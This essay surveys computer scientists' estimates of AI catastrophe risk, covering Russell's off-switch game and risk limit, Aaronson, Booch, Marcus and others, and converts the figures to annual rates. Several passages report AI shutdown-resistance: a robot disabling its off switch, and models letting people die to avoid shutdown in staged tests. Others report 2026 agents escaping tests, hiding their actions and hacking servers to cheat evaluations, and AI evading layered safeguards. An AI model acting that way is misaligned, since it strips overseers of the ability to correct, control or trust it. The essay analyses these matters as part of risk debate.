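Waiting is clearly the best option. The robot keeps its off switch because the person will use it only when the trip would be a mistake, and avoiding that mistake also serves the robot's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its action would be good or bad.

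But people make mistakes, and robots can become very confident. The table shows what happens if the person makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time.

| Chance, in the robot's view, that she doesn't want the coffee | Her error rate | Act without asking | Ask and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 2 | 8 |
| 20% | 10% | 2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 10% | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| 0% | 10% | 10 | 9 |

Once the robot is 99 per cent sure, it does better by ignoring her. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong would disable the switch in exactly the situation the switch was for, and a robot that has watched people for years will probably be confident about many things. The safety of the design therefore depends on the robot staying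 unsure about whatever it has misunderstood, which is hard to arrange because its designers may have misunderstood the same thing.

Making the robot unsure about everything wouldn't work either, because it would keep asking and achieve very little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, which would be a problem for a system meant to run a company. In their game, the robot also can learn only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and called the original paper's assumptions about beliefs and error "typically not realistic".

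A bigger gap is that the robot in the game already has the aim of doing what is best for the person, and nobody knows how to give a large neural network that aim reliably. This may be why Russell's proposal can sound both easy and hard. Air Mail reports that he thinks a relatively straightforward change of approach would reduce the risk, but he told Whitworth that the route to safe superintelligence is "a long, narrow, difficult technology path" that the industry isn't following. The idea is simple to explain, but it hasn't produced anything that competes with today's language models.

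### One in a hundred million a year

Russell bases his safety limit on a comparison with nuclear power. He told Whitworth that if people accept a one in ten million annual chance of a meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction "has got to be one in 100 million" or even one in a billion. In his deposition he said that people would accept a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", and that it should be no higher than the background risk from asteroids. Toby Ord estimates the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million per century, which is also about one in 100 million per year.

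Sources differ on the figure for meltdowns. Koch, in a column about Russell's views, gives one in a million per year. The difference hardly affects Russell's argument, which is only that extinction is far worse than a meltdown and so requires a stricter limit.

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade shows how far apart the two sides are. If the risk is the same every year, a total of 10 per cent over ten years means an annual risk r such that

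(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9, so r ≈ 0.0105, or about 1 per cent.

An annual risk of 0.0105 is about a million times Russell's limit of 0.00000001. At that limit, the cumulative risk would take about ten million years to reach 10 per cent.

Russell said that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Measured against one in 100 million, this implies an annual risk of 0.1 to 1 per cent, the closest he has come to giving a figure. However, he apparently based his comparison on other people's numbers, so it would be wrong to list this range as his p(doom).

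With a gap this wide, the quality of the estimates matters less than one might expect. If Hubinger is a thousand times too pessimistic, the risk is still a thousand times above the limit. Even the 0.01 per cent that people attribute to LeCun would be a hundred times above the limit if it covers a century. Andrew Ng's figure of one in ten million per century is one in a billion per year, which would satisfy Russell's strictest version of the limit. But Ng called his calculation hypothetical, and believing that the risk is low is much easier than demonstrating it, as Russell wants developers to do.

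Russell has made this demand in several forms. Fortune (2023) reported that he called on governments worldwide to set red lines. In a written statement for the US Senate, he said that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. At a 2026 summit in India, he asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV. AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026) reports that, in a Guardian column that June, he called for licences with minimum safety standards that developers would have to meet before they build and release the most advanced systems.

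### Language models don't work like the coffee robot

The argument about fixed objectives was developed with planning machines in mind, and a large language model isn't one. Its developers train it on a fixed objective, such as predicting the next word, but the finished model doesn't search for the best way to achieve that objective. It can do a task without calculating whether disabling its off switch would help.

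Russell answers that language models are, if anything, harder to trust. Koch reports his view that these systems are "grown" rather than designed, and that training amounts to saying "good dog" or "bad dog". Russell cited transcripts in which an AI that knew a child was suicidal offered to keep the child company during the suicide. In his deposition he said there was evidence that models "are willing to let human beings die" to avoid being switched off. This evidence seems to come from staged tests like those Bengio cites, which provide little evidence about ordinary use. Companies now also train models with reinforcement learning to finish long tasks, which should make them behave more like the coffee robot than the chatbots of 2023 did.

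This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the argument. Russell could prove that the coffee robot would resist being switched off, whereas he can say only that nobody knows what a language model will do. That makes it less certain that a catastrophe would follow, but even harder for a developer to prove that one won't. The objection therefore weakens his prediction more than it weakens his demand for proof.

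He also told Whitworth that he doubted language models would lead to human-level AI, because they had "used up all the high-quality text in the universe" and might have reached a plateau. There was little sign of a plateau in 2026, and by October even LeCun accepted that language models do very well at mathematics and programming.

### Whether anyone could prove it

No known method can show that an AI system has less than a one in 100 million chance per year of causing extinction, and testing alone certainly can't. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in 100 million years, one would need to observe about 300 million years of operation without a failure. A million copies could complete that in 300 years, but they would all share the same hidden fault, and none of them would be in the situation that matters, where the system really could take over.

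Nuclear engineers have the same problem, since nobody has run a reactor for ten million years. They list the ways a plant could fail, estimate how often each part breaks, and multiply. Suppose an AI company had four safeguards, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If they failed independently, the chance that all four would fail is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. But an AI system, unlike a broken valve in a reactor, could look for ways around the other safeguards, and one clever enough to get past the first might well get past the rest. If it then had a 50 per cent chance of getting past each of the remaining three, the chance that all four would fail is 0.01 × 0.5³, or one in 800.

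In a 2026 interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, Russell admitted that it is hard even to define exactly what "safe" means for AI, whereas for an aircraft it is fairly easy. He doesn't accept this as a reason to drop the requirement. When companies say that they shouldn't face a numerical limit because they don't know how to meet one, he replies that nobody would accept that argument from the operator of a nuclear power station.

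Russell is right that ignorance is a poor excuse, but a precise limit can give a false impression of rigour. If a regulator asked for one in 100 million, companies would produce long reports arriving at that figure, and the regulator would have trouble telling a good report from a bad one. A few simple requirements, such as showing that a system can't escape from its test environment, might be easier to enforce, though meeting them would not prove that the risk was below any particular number.

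### What the limit would forbid

If nobody can meet the limit, it amounts to a ban, at least for now. Russell told Handelsblatt that the 2025 call on superintelligence, which he signed, was not meant as a ban, since development could go ahead once its conditions were met. The call would amount to a permanent ban only if safe superintelligence is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see no way to build it, but Russell thinks it can be done. He hopes that if the AI bubble bursts, researchers would have a decade to redirect the technology.

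If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, waiting a year would lead to six million more deaths. Going ahead a year early with a 1 per cent risk of extinction would cause 80 million expected deaths, so waiting would clearly be right. With a risk of one in a million, the expected deaths would fall to 8,000, but Russell's limit would still rule out going ahead. Counting only people alive today, the expected deaths from waiting and from going ahead are equal in this example when the risk is about one in 1,300, which is far higher than any risk Russell would accept.

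There are two decent answers to this. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, which makes it much worse than eight billion deaths. And most people have never agreed to take the risk. Russell asked Whitworth what gives the people who want to speed up AI development the right to end the human race "without asking us". He compares the situation to the whole world having to board an untested plane that will never land. The argument about consent has limits, since people dying of a disease that AI might cure haven't agreed to wait either. Still, it explains why he would let the public, rather than the companies, decide what risk is acceptable.

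A limit in one country might also let another take the lead. Russell replies that China already makes companies submit their AI systems to rigorous government testing, and that the United States is "to some extent" the exception. To enforce the rules, he would like chips that check whether software is safe before running it, though he concedes that these will be hard to build. Someone would also first have to work out what makes a program safe.

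According to Russell, many of the people he wants to regulate would welcome it. Fortune (2026) reports his belief that the head of every major AI company "wants to disarm" but can't do it alone, because investors would replace anyone who tried. He told the jury in Musk's case much the same in May 2026, when ABC News reported his view that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. One chief executive, whom he won't name, told him that governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that such a disaster was the best outcome to hope for. Nobody outside these private conversations can check what the executives said, and a company that doesn't expect regulation risks little by saying it wants it.

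## Other senior computer scientists outside deep learning

Stuart Russell thinks people would accept a risk of at most one in a hundred million. People have quoted Scott Aaronson's 2 per cent as his p(doom) since early 2023, but it also began as a risk he would accept. Most computer scientists outside deep learning who estimate the risk put it at 3 per cent or less, though Aaronson's latest range goes up to 50 per cent. Several others have signed or written warnings without giving a number.

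### Scott Aaronson: the risk he accepts and the risk he expects

In February 2023, Aaronson (2023) gave curiosity as a central reason for wanting language models to exist in *Should GPT exist?*. He also proposed a "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said his own might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took 0.02 as his estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but he soon wrote that he had never said it was.

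The highest risk a person would accept is different from the risk they expect. A patient might accept a 5 per cent chance of dying in an operation that the surgeon thinks carries a 0.1 per cent chance. If the patient learns that the disease is worse than they thought, that should raise the risk they would accept but not the estimated risk of the operation.

In the same post that corrected the misunderstanding, though, Aaronson gave an expected risk, and it was also about 2 per cent.

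| When | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | up to 2% | existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers |
| March 2023 | about 2% | the generative AI race plays a central causal role in human extinction |
| December 2023 | about 2% | the "classic" scenario of an AI like the paperclip maximiser |
| December 2023 | "much higher" | an existential catastrophe in which AI is involved in some way |
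| October 2026 | 5–50% | doom, depending on the definition |

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. His estimate therefore stayed the same between March and December 2023 while the event it referred to became narrower. A nuclear war caused by the AI race would count under the March wording but not the December one. Lists gave his number without the event. Later in March 2023, for example, Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed him at 2 per cent, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 90.

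In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson wrote that even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at well above 2 per cent, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. He expects AI to be part of everything people do, and therefore part of any catastrophe, with survivors disagreeing about how much AI was to blame.

In December, Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, offered a derivation of his 2 per cent that he plainly meant as a joke. He had taken the geometric mean of what his rationalist friends would consider sane, about 50 per cent, and what his other friends would, about 0.1 per cent, so that both camps would sneer at him equally. The sum does work:

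√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

Hinton seems to do something similar in earnest.

He had another reason for favouring AI research "with extreme caution". He thought the AI race was about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, and perhaps more likely. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century would be 10 per cent without AI. If AI adds 2 percentage points by causing new catastrophes and removes 3 by preventing others, the total falls to 9 per cent, and even someone with no curiosity should want to go ahead. But this compares the race only with having no AI. A slower approach, which the calculation leaves out, might keep most of the 3-point reduction and avoid some of the 2-point increase.

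### Does knowledge improve goals?

Aaronson gave a low figure mainly because he doubted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He accepted that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 can care mostly about heroin, but said that separating intelligence from goals to that degree is not trivial. He argued that education has on the whole given people better goals as well as better means, and that the AI in the paperclip story would have mastered moral philosophy without ever using it to question its orders.

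He cited the Second World War as evidence, describing it as a civilisation-scale test of the thesis. In his account, the more moral side won, partly because it attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people.

This is weak evidence even about humans. One of his readers pointed out that German universities were among the best in the world right up to the Nazi takeover, so learning didn't prevent it. Many Allied physicists were on that side because the Nazis had driven them out for being Jewish, and the Allies also included Stalin. Education can appeal to a human pupil's sympathy and shame. The dispute is over whether an AI has anything similar that its reading could appeal to.

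The theorist Boaz Barak, who commented on the post, made the more practical objection that the standard story requires an AI that behaves perfectly until it strikes, and modern AI systems can't do anything perfectly. The agents that escaped from their tests in the summer of 2026 somewhat support him, since they tried to hide their actions and got caught. However, a system only has to deceive well enough that its overseers don't notice, and nobody knows how many attempts went unnoticed.

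### What Aaronson says now

In 2023 Aaronson thought it plausible that AI would consist of tools no more able to plot against people than Windows 11. He did not support calls for a pause, because he thought people could recognise an AI that was only slightly dangerous in time. He wrote in *AI safety* that everything depended on whether there would be a "sharp turn", in which one version was harmless and the next a threat to humanity.

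By August 2026 Aaronson was writing that AI agents were breaking out and hacking into servers, as the rationalists had been mocked for predicting, though so far "merely" to cheat on their evaluations. He doubted that this was literally humanity's last year alive. In September, he recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that twenty years earlier sceptical computer scientists, himself included, used to say they would worry once AI agents escaped containment and conspired to hack websites, and once AI solved the great open problems of mathematics. Both had now happened. An OpenAI model had just solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem, in the version with an external force. He summed up his position by typing a scream about a hundred letters long, and wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and he himself had been wrong.

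It's a good argument against people who keep changing what evidence would persuade them, but it is less clear how much it should change a probability estimate. Solving Navier–Stokes shows that AI is extremely capable, which Aaronson had not ruled out when he gave his 2 per cent estimate. The escapes bear more directly on what AI systems try to do, but he had allowed for a period of recognisable, minor danger.

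In a video interview in late October 2026 he gave 5 to 50 per cent, depending on the definition of doom. The range covers "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" and AI plays a causal role, so much of it may just put a number on the "much higher" he gave in 2023. If the 5 per cent is for roughly the same narrow scenario as his earlier 2 per cent, which he hasn't said, the increase is a modest update. The events in between would have to be about 2.6 times as likely in a world heading for that scenario as in one that isn't. Going from 2 to 50 per cent would require them to be 49 times as likely.

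He was working on safety for OpenAI when he wrote the 2023 posts. In June 2026, he wrote that he had avoided startup equity to protect his neutrality, while friends became millionaires or billionaires.

### Grady Booch: all the oxygen in the room

By December 2023, Grady Booch had likened his p(doom) to the chance of "all the oxygen in my room spontaneously moving to a corner" and suffocating him, which can be calculated, unlike the chance of an AI catastrophe.

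A small room of about 22 cubic metres holds 1,000 moles of air. About 21 per cent of that is oxygen, or 1.26 × 10²⁶ molecules. Let the corner be one eighth of the room. Each molecule is there one eighth of the time, more or less independently of the others, so the chance of finding them all there at a given moment is

(1/8)^(1.26 × 10²⁶) ≈ 10^(−1.1 × 10²⁶).

Written as a decimal, this has about 110 trillion trillion zeros before the first other digit. At one zero a second, writing it out would take roughly 260 million times as long as the universe has existed. Waiting hardly helps either. If the air reshuffled itself a trillion times a second for the whole age of the universe, that would remove about 30 of the zeros. (And to suffocate Booch, the oxygen would have to stay in the corner for several minutes.)

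Nobody could base such a belief about AI on evidence. Suppose Booch saw something a million times more likely in a world where AI was about to kill everyone than in one where it wasn't. That should remove six zeros from his odds, so he would need nearly 20 trillion trillion such observations before he thought the danger was as likely as not. He would also have to rule out a mistake in his reasoning. If he allowed a one in a million chance of one, and a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in that case, his p(doom) would be at least one in 100 million, which is vastly higher than the figure he gave.

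Booch was presumably exaggerating for effect, and "practically zero" is a fair reading. He gives his reasons in a TED talk, *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, which was online by February 2017. In it, he describes designing an AI for a crewed mission to Mars. A radio signal takes 13 minutes on average to reach Mars, so the ship has to carry its own mission control. He needed something very like HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001*, but without the homicidal tendencies.

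He thought this was a hard engineering problem but not a frightening one, because engineers teach such systems rather than program them. In his example, a legal assistant that learns from a body of law also picks up the mercy and justice in it. Yet a few minutes earlier, while listing things AI could do, he had said of building systems with an ethical and moral foundation, "This we must learn how to do," so his confidence about values depends on a skill that he said still had to be learned.

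Booch also argued that intelligence does not by itself give a system power: "Super knowing is very different than super doing". He said HAL was dangerous only because it controlled every part of the ship, and a superintelligence would need the same control over the whole world. It would also have to compete with human economies for resources, and people could always unplug it. He argued that a terrorist could not train such a system without others noticing, because training takes far more resources than an individual has.

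That last argument is much weaker now. Training a leading model is still far beyond an individual, but anyone can download one that a company has already trained. The gap between having knowledge and acting on it has also narrowed. In 2017 an AI could act only through what its builders had connected it to, whereas the agents of 2026 run programs on the internet and have broken into computers they were never meant to reach. That is still very far from control over the whole world. Booch could reasonably say that no present system could kill everyone, but this doesn't support a claim about all future ones.

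He seems unshaken. In an early 2026 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, he compared AI coding tools to the first compilers, which also made programmers fear for their jobs, and told developers that their problems were staying the same even as their tools changed.

### Gary Marcus: extinction and lesser catastrophes

Gary Marcus has distinguished catastrophe from extinction more carefully than most. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he didn't sign the statement on extinction two months later, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported. He asked why people who really believed in the risk were working on the technology. He could imagine criminals using AI to cause mayhem and manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blaming Russia, and a resulting conflict ending in nuclear war. "Extinction?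 I don't know", he said in the same interview, which Taipei Times (2023) also carried.

In *p(doom)*, Marcus (2023) proposed a second quantity, p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills 1 per cent or more of the population (about 80 million people). By his figures, Covid killed about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of that threshold. He thought extinction would be hard to cause even on purpose, because it would mean killing everyone on Earth. He found a catastrophe much easier to imagine and thought it didn't require superintelligence. He worried more about armies and employers relying on mediocre AI than about AI too clever to control.

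He gave no number for either quantity, but said that p(doom) was neither 0 nor 100 per cent. He also said that people who dismissed it because nobody could estimate it were confusing what they could know with what could happen.

Marcus's estimate of the probability of extinction has since changed considerably. In May 2025 he debated Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates. The blurb of Shapira's *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* gave Marcus's estimate as "less than 1%", and Marcus himself called extinction "vanishingly unlikely". Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put the probability at "maybe 3%".

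The reason was Elon Musk, whose company xAI released Grok 4 that July. The chatbot praised Hitler, and Musk said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Marcus had always thought malicious AI unlikely and expected people to stop a terrorist before the damage became total. But he thought someone with Musk's money, following and influence over governments, who wanted to build billions of robots and couldn't control his own chatbot, might do much more harm than a terrorist.

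A p(doom) rarely rises because of one man's conduct. The increase is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where Marcus says that Musk's chance of getting a billion robots out is near zero this decade and not much higher in the next, and that Grok is hardly smart enough to plan world domination. If so, most of the 3 per cent risk must lie in the distant future or come from other reckless people. Marcus gave no time frame for his estimate, saying only that he was betting on humanity for the foreseeable future.

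### Not by 2030

Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told CNN's viewers not to worry about that scenario. He defended Coxon against people smearing him. He thought the post was valuable evidence of what researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but did not think their technical skill gave them much insight into how the world works.

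He argued that even if machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to the death of every human. He doesn't expect machines to want to take over soon, though he does expect superintelligence eventually. He had never seen anyone explain this with any sophistication. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attempts an explanation, but he found that part weak. He wrote that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work.

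This argument is persuasive for a deadline of 2030. Four years leave little time for unknown technology, so if nobody can describe a route, there probably isn't one. The argument gets weaker over longer horizons because, as Marcus himself wrote in 2023, his failure to think of a convincing scenario while sitting on his couch proved little, since people had once been unable to imagine heavier-than-air flight. The war may also be the wrong picture. An AI system that already controlled the economy wouldn't have to hunt down the last survivors in a week. It could take as long as it liked, or leave them with no way to feed themselves.

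The essay also doesn't replace the 3 per cent estimate, which had no deadline. Marcus has become more insistent about lesser disasters. On 5 October 2026, he warned that AI would cause deaths and that letting the companies police themselves wasn't enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

In a comment on Aaronson's blog in December 2023, Ernest Davis, a specialist in common-sense reasoning who wrote *Rebooting AI* with Marcus, put the chance that AI would be the primary driver of "some apocalyptic scenario within the next 200 years" at less than 1 per cent. Spread evenly over that period, this is at most one in 20,000 a year, or up to 5,000 times Russell's limit. Davis added that his predictions clearly weren't worth much, since he had once been certain that nothing like YouTube would ever exist.

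### Melanie Mitchell and Rodney Brooks

Melanie Mitchell and Rodney Brooks don't seem to have published a probability, but both have doubts that come from long experience of how hard it is to build intelligence. In a 2019 New York Times article responding to Russell, Mitchell argued that superintelligence, as described by those who worry about it, is a muddled idea because the machine would be far smarter than people at everything yet unable to see what they obviously mean. In her view, a machine that really understood the world and was told to cut carbon emissions would understand that nobody wants it to do so by killing everyone.

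This argument resembles Aaronson's doubt about paperclips. Like Ng's point that AI systems already know what people want, it overlooks that a system can know what people want without acting on it, just as a tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually knows what parliament intended.

Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* adds that people wrongly assume progress on narrow tasks leads step by step to general intelligence. Tasks people find easy, such as making sense of a street scene, can be the hardest for machines, and human thought may depend on having a body. She also took the sceptical side in the 2023 Munk Debate.

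Such arguments need checking against current systems every few months. When Aaronson asked his readers for their views in December 2023, the physicist Mark Srednicki replied that even human-level AI was nowhere close, and that ChatGPT hadn't yet learned to multiply. Less than three years later, AI had solved Navier–Stokes and refuted the Jacobian conjecture, another famous open problem. Mitchell could fairly reply that mathematics suits machines because a program can check a proof, whereas nothing can check a judgement about people in the same way. She may therefore still be right that AI's lack of common sense will lead it to make odd and stupid mistakes. But that is no longer a good reason to think AI will stay too limited to be dangerous, and a powerful system that makes stupid mistakes is still worrying.

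Brooks wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he argued that when people see a machine perform a task, they assume it knows everything a person who could do that task would know. He added that new technology takes longer to put to use than people expect, because factories keep old equipment for decades.

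Brooks's second argument works well for robots but badly for software. Any route to extinction that needs millions of walking robots has to wait until someone builds them, and Marcus relied on the same point about Musk. But a company can replace its model for every customer in one afternoon, and the agents that broke into other people's servers in 2026 needed no new hardware. So slow deployment probably delays physical dangers much more than cyberattacks or manipulation, and Brooks's figure of a few hundred years now looks far too confident.

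### Judea Pearl and Andrew Yao

Judea Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning. He has long criticised deep learning for finding correlations rather than causes, but he was less relaxed about AI than Brooks. In an interview for Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he compared AI to a new species of animal that would be tame at first, like chickens and dogs, and later act on its own. He wanted people to be very careful, but admitted that he didn't know how to be careful without suppressing science.

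Andrew Yao, who won the 2000 Turing Award for his work on the theory of computation and now teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-wrote the 2023 paper on extreme risks with Bengio and Hinton. He also helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have called for limits on AI systems that copy themselves or seek power. Neither he nor Pearl appears to have given a probability of AI catastrophe.

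### Whether distance from deep learning goes with a lower figure

Nine of the scientists discussed so far, five in deep learning and four outside it, have given something usable as an expected probability. From lowest to highest, using Aaronson's 2 per cent and Hinton's private figure, they are Booch, Ng, LeCun, Davis, Aaronson, Marcus, Bengio, Hinton and Duvenaud. The top three all work in deep learning.

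Nine people are too few to establish this apparent pattern. If the labels "inside" and "outside" were assigned at random, the four outsiders would rank at least this low about one time in five. Aaronson's new range allows him to be placed above Bengio, which would raise that chance to more than one in four. The nine also didn't all estimate the probability of the same event, and they are a poor sample because they were chosen for being famous and willing to talk.

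The ranking also leaves out everyone who declined to give a number, including most of the worried computer scientists outside deep learning. Russell, Pearl and Yao are missing, as is Moshe Vardi, a logician who signed the 2023 statement on extinction and told Shapira that people are not doomed but "screwed". Sceptics such as Mitchell and Brooks are missing too. Lehmann (2026) interviewed another sceptic that October in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

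Computer scientists' doubts about deep learning don't reliably predict how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Marcus, Mitchell and Pearl have all criticised the method for years, but they disagree about the danger. Someone with a low opinion of today's systems may think a catastrophe is unlikely, or may think it is more likely if governments and armies are about to rely on those systems.

Concern about AI may also differ between people who prove theorems and people who build things that have to work outside a laboratory. The theorists Aaronson, Yao and Vardi are all worried, while the engineers Booch and Brooks are not. This is weak evidence, since the pattern is apparent only after seeing who holds which view, and LeCun and Hinton both build things but disagree about the risk. But AI did affect theorists' work first. Aaronson doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because anybody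 needs him to, and his 13-year-old daughter joked that if she wanted to become a mathematician, she had perhaps two weeks left. Roboticists, whose machines still struggle with stairs and door handles, have had no comparable experience.

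## The statements side by side, and how they changed after 2022

Only four of the scientists discussed so far have given a probability of AI catastrophe for a definite number of years: Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Ng, David Duvenaud and Ernest Davis. The table also includes Shane Legg, whose period starts when human-level AI arrives. The event, horizon and condition are those of each scientist's latest figure, or of the latest statement if the scientist gave no figure. A blank cell means the scientist didn't say. "First-hand" means the scientist wrote the words or was quoted directly.

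| Scientist | Latest statement on the risk | Latest figure | Event | Horizon | Condition | First-hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Nov 2026: "a significant chance" | 10% (Sept 2026) | AI kills all humans | 10 years | | yes |
| Bengio | Nov 2026: "racing towards huge dangers" | about 20% (July 2023) | catastrophe, probably including severe damage to human rights and democracy | | | yes |
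| LeCun | Oct 2026: not worried "at all" | below 0.01% (by April 2024) | AI wipes out humanity | | | statement yes, figure no |
| Ng | Sept 2026: "more science fiction than science" | 1 in 10 million (Dec 2023) | AI takeover that ends in extinction | 100 years | | yes |
| Li | Aug 2026: extinction stories distract from policy | none given | | | | no |
| Clune | May 2024: co-wrote the *Science* paper on extreme risks | none given | marginalisation or extinction of humanity | | AI progress goes unchecked | yes |
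| Duvenaud | Aug 2025: the figure itself | 70–80% | almost everything he values is gone | by 2100 | | yes |
| Legg | 2011: the figure itself | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | human extinction | within a year of human-level AI | somebody builds human-level AI | yes |
| Sutton | Sept 2025: succession is inevitable | none given | succession, which he doesn't count as a harm | | | yes |
| Barto | March 2025: current fears are overblown | none given | | | | no |
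| Schmidhuber | undated: "not worried at all" | none given | | | | yes |
| Russell | June 2026: developers should need a licence | none given | | | | no |
| Aaronson | Oct 2026: the figure itself | 5–50% | doom in which AI plays a causal role | | | yes |
| Booch | by Dec 2023: the figure itself | practically zero | doom | | | no |
| Marcus | Oct 2026: AI will cause deaths | "maybe 3%" (July 2025) | human extinction | | | yes |
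| Davis | Dec 2023: the figure itself | under 1% | AI is the main driver of an apocalyptic scenario | 200 years | | yes |
| Mitchell | 2023: took the sceptical side in the Munk Debate | none given | | | | yes |
| Brooks | 2014: worrying is a mistake | none given | malevolent AI | next few hundred years | | yes |
| Pearl | 2018: AI is like a new species | none given | | | | yes |
| Yao | May 2024: co-wrote the *Science* paper | none given | marginalisation or extinction of humanity | | AI progress goes unchecked | yes |

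Hinton's latest statement does not include a number. When Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him whether AI might really exterminate mankind, he replied that there was "a significant chance of that". The table therefore uses his September figure. Constantin, reporting on Hinton's October interview with The Guardian, gives 10 to 20 per cent over the coming decades, but presents this as an estimate Hinton had already made.

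LeCun's figure is the least certain entry, because he may never have given it himself.

### Which figures can be compared

Hinton's September figure, Ng's, Marcus's, Legg's and the one people attribute to LeCun are all for human extinction. The figures from Bengio, Duvenaud, Aaronson and Davis cover a wider range of outcomes. A figure for a wider range only sets an upper limit on the chance of extinction, so Bengio's 20 per cent and Hinton's 10 don't show that Bengio is more worried than Hinton. Bengio's 20 per cent could, for example, be made up of 3 per cent for extinction and 17 for the collapse of democracy.

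Two estimates by Paul Christiano, the former head of alignment at OpenAI, show how much a stated probability can depend on the event chosen, even when the person's beliefs about AI stay the same. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, in 2023 he gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. As an illustration, if Bengio's 20 per cent divided in the same proportion, his estimate of the chance that most people die would be about 9 per cent, though he may divide it quite differently.

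Hinton's own figures also don't show whether his estimate went up or down, because they are for different events. In April 2025 he gave 10 to 20 per cent for an AI takeover, and in September 2026 he accepted 10 per cent for the death of everybody. AI could take over and keep people alive, and terrorists could use an AI-designed virus to kill everyone without any takeover.

Sutton calls succession "inevitable" but rejects the judgement that it is a disaster, so his statement doesn't belong on this scale. Anyone who lists it as a p(doom) of 100 per cent has added that judgement themselves.

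### From a total to an annual rate

Even two figures for the same event are hard to compare if they cover different periods. One way around this is to convert each of them to an average annual rate. Suppose the danger is equally great at every moment, with a rate of r per year. The chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is then e^(−rT). If p is the total probability over those years, that chance must equal 1 − p, so

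r = −ln(1 − p) / T,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ten per cent over thirty years gives 0.105 / 30, or about 0.35 per cent a year. Ten per cent over ten years gives 0.105 / 10, or about 1.05 per cent. An unchanged figure with a third of the horizon means three times the yearly risk.

Dividing the total probability p by the number of years T gives roughly the right annual rate when p is small, but too low a rate when p is large. Because the catastrophe can happen only once, a risk of 1 per cent a year gives a total risk of about 53 per cent over 75 years, not 75 per cent. A total of 75 per cent over the same period requires a rate of about 1.85 per cent a year.

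| Statement | Total and period | Average annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, December 2023 | 1 in 10 million over 100 years | 0.0000001% |
| Davis, December 2023 | under 1% over 200 years | under 0.005% |
| Median of AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% over 100 years | 0.05% |
| Hinton, with the thirty-year horizon of some press accounts | 10–20% over 30 years | 0.35–0.74% |
| Hinton, July 2025 | 20% over 20 years | 1.12% |
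| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% over 10 years | 1.05% |
| Duvenaud, August 2025 | 70–80% over 75 years | 1.6–2.1% |

Between July 2025 and September 2026, Hinton's figure and the period it covered both halved, so the annual rate barely changed. The event also became stricter, from catastrophic harm to the death of everyone, so he had probably become more worried.

The comparison with a thirty-year horizon is less solid because that horizon comes from reporters. According to 凤凰网, Hinton himself described how much closer the danger has come. His account supports a rise in the yearly risk implied by his estimates, but it doesn't prove that the risk tripled.

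The median researcher in the 2023 survey, which Wikipedia cites, gave 5 per cent for human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power within a century. Hinton's 10 per cent is twice that, but his risk per year is about twenty times as high. On the same per-year basis, the gap between Hinton and Ng widens from a factor of a million to about ten million.

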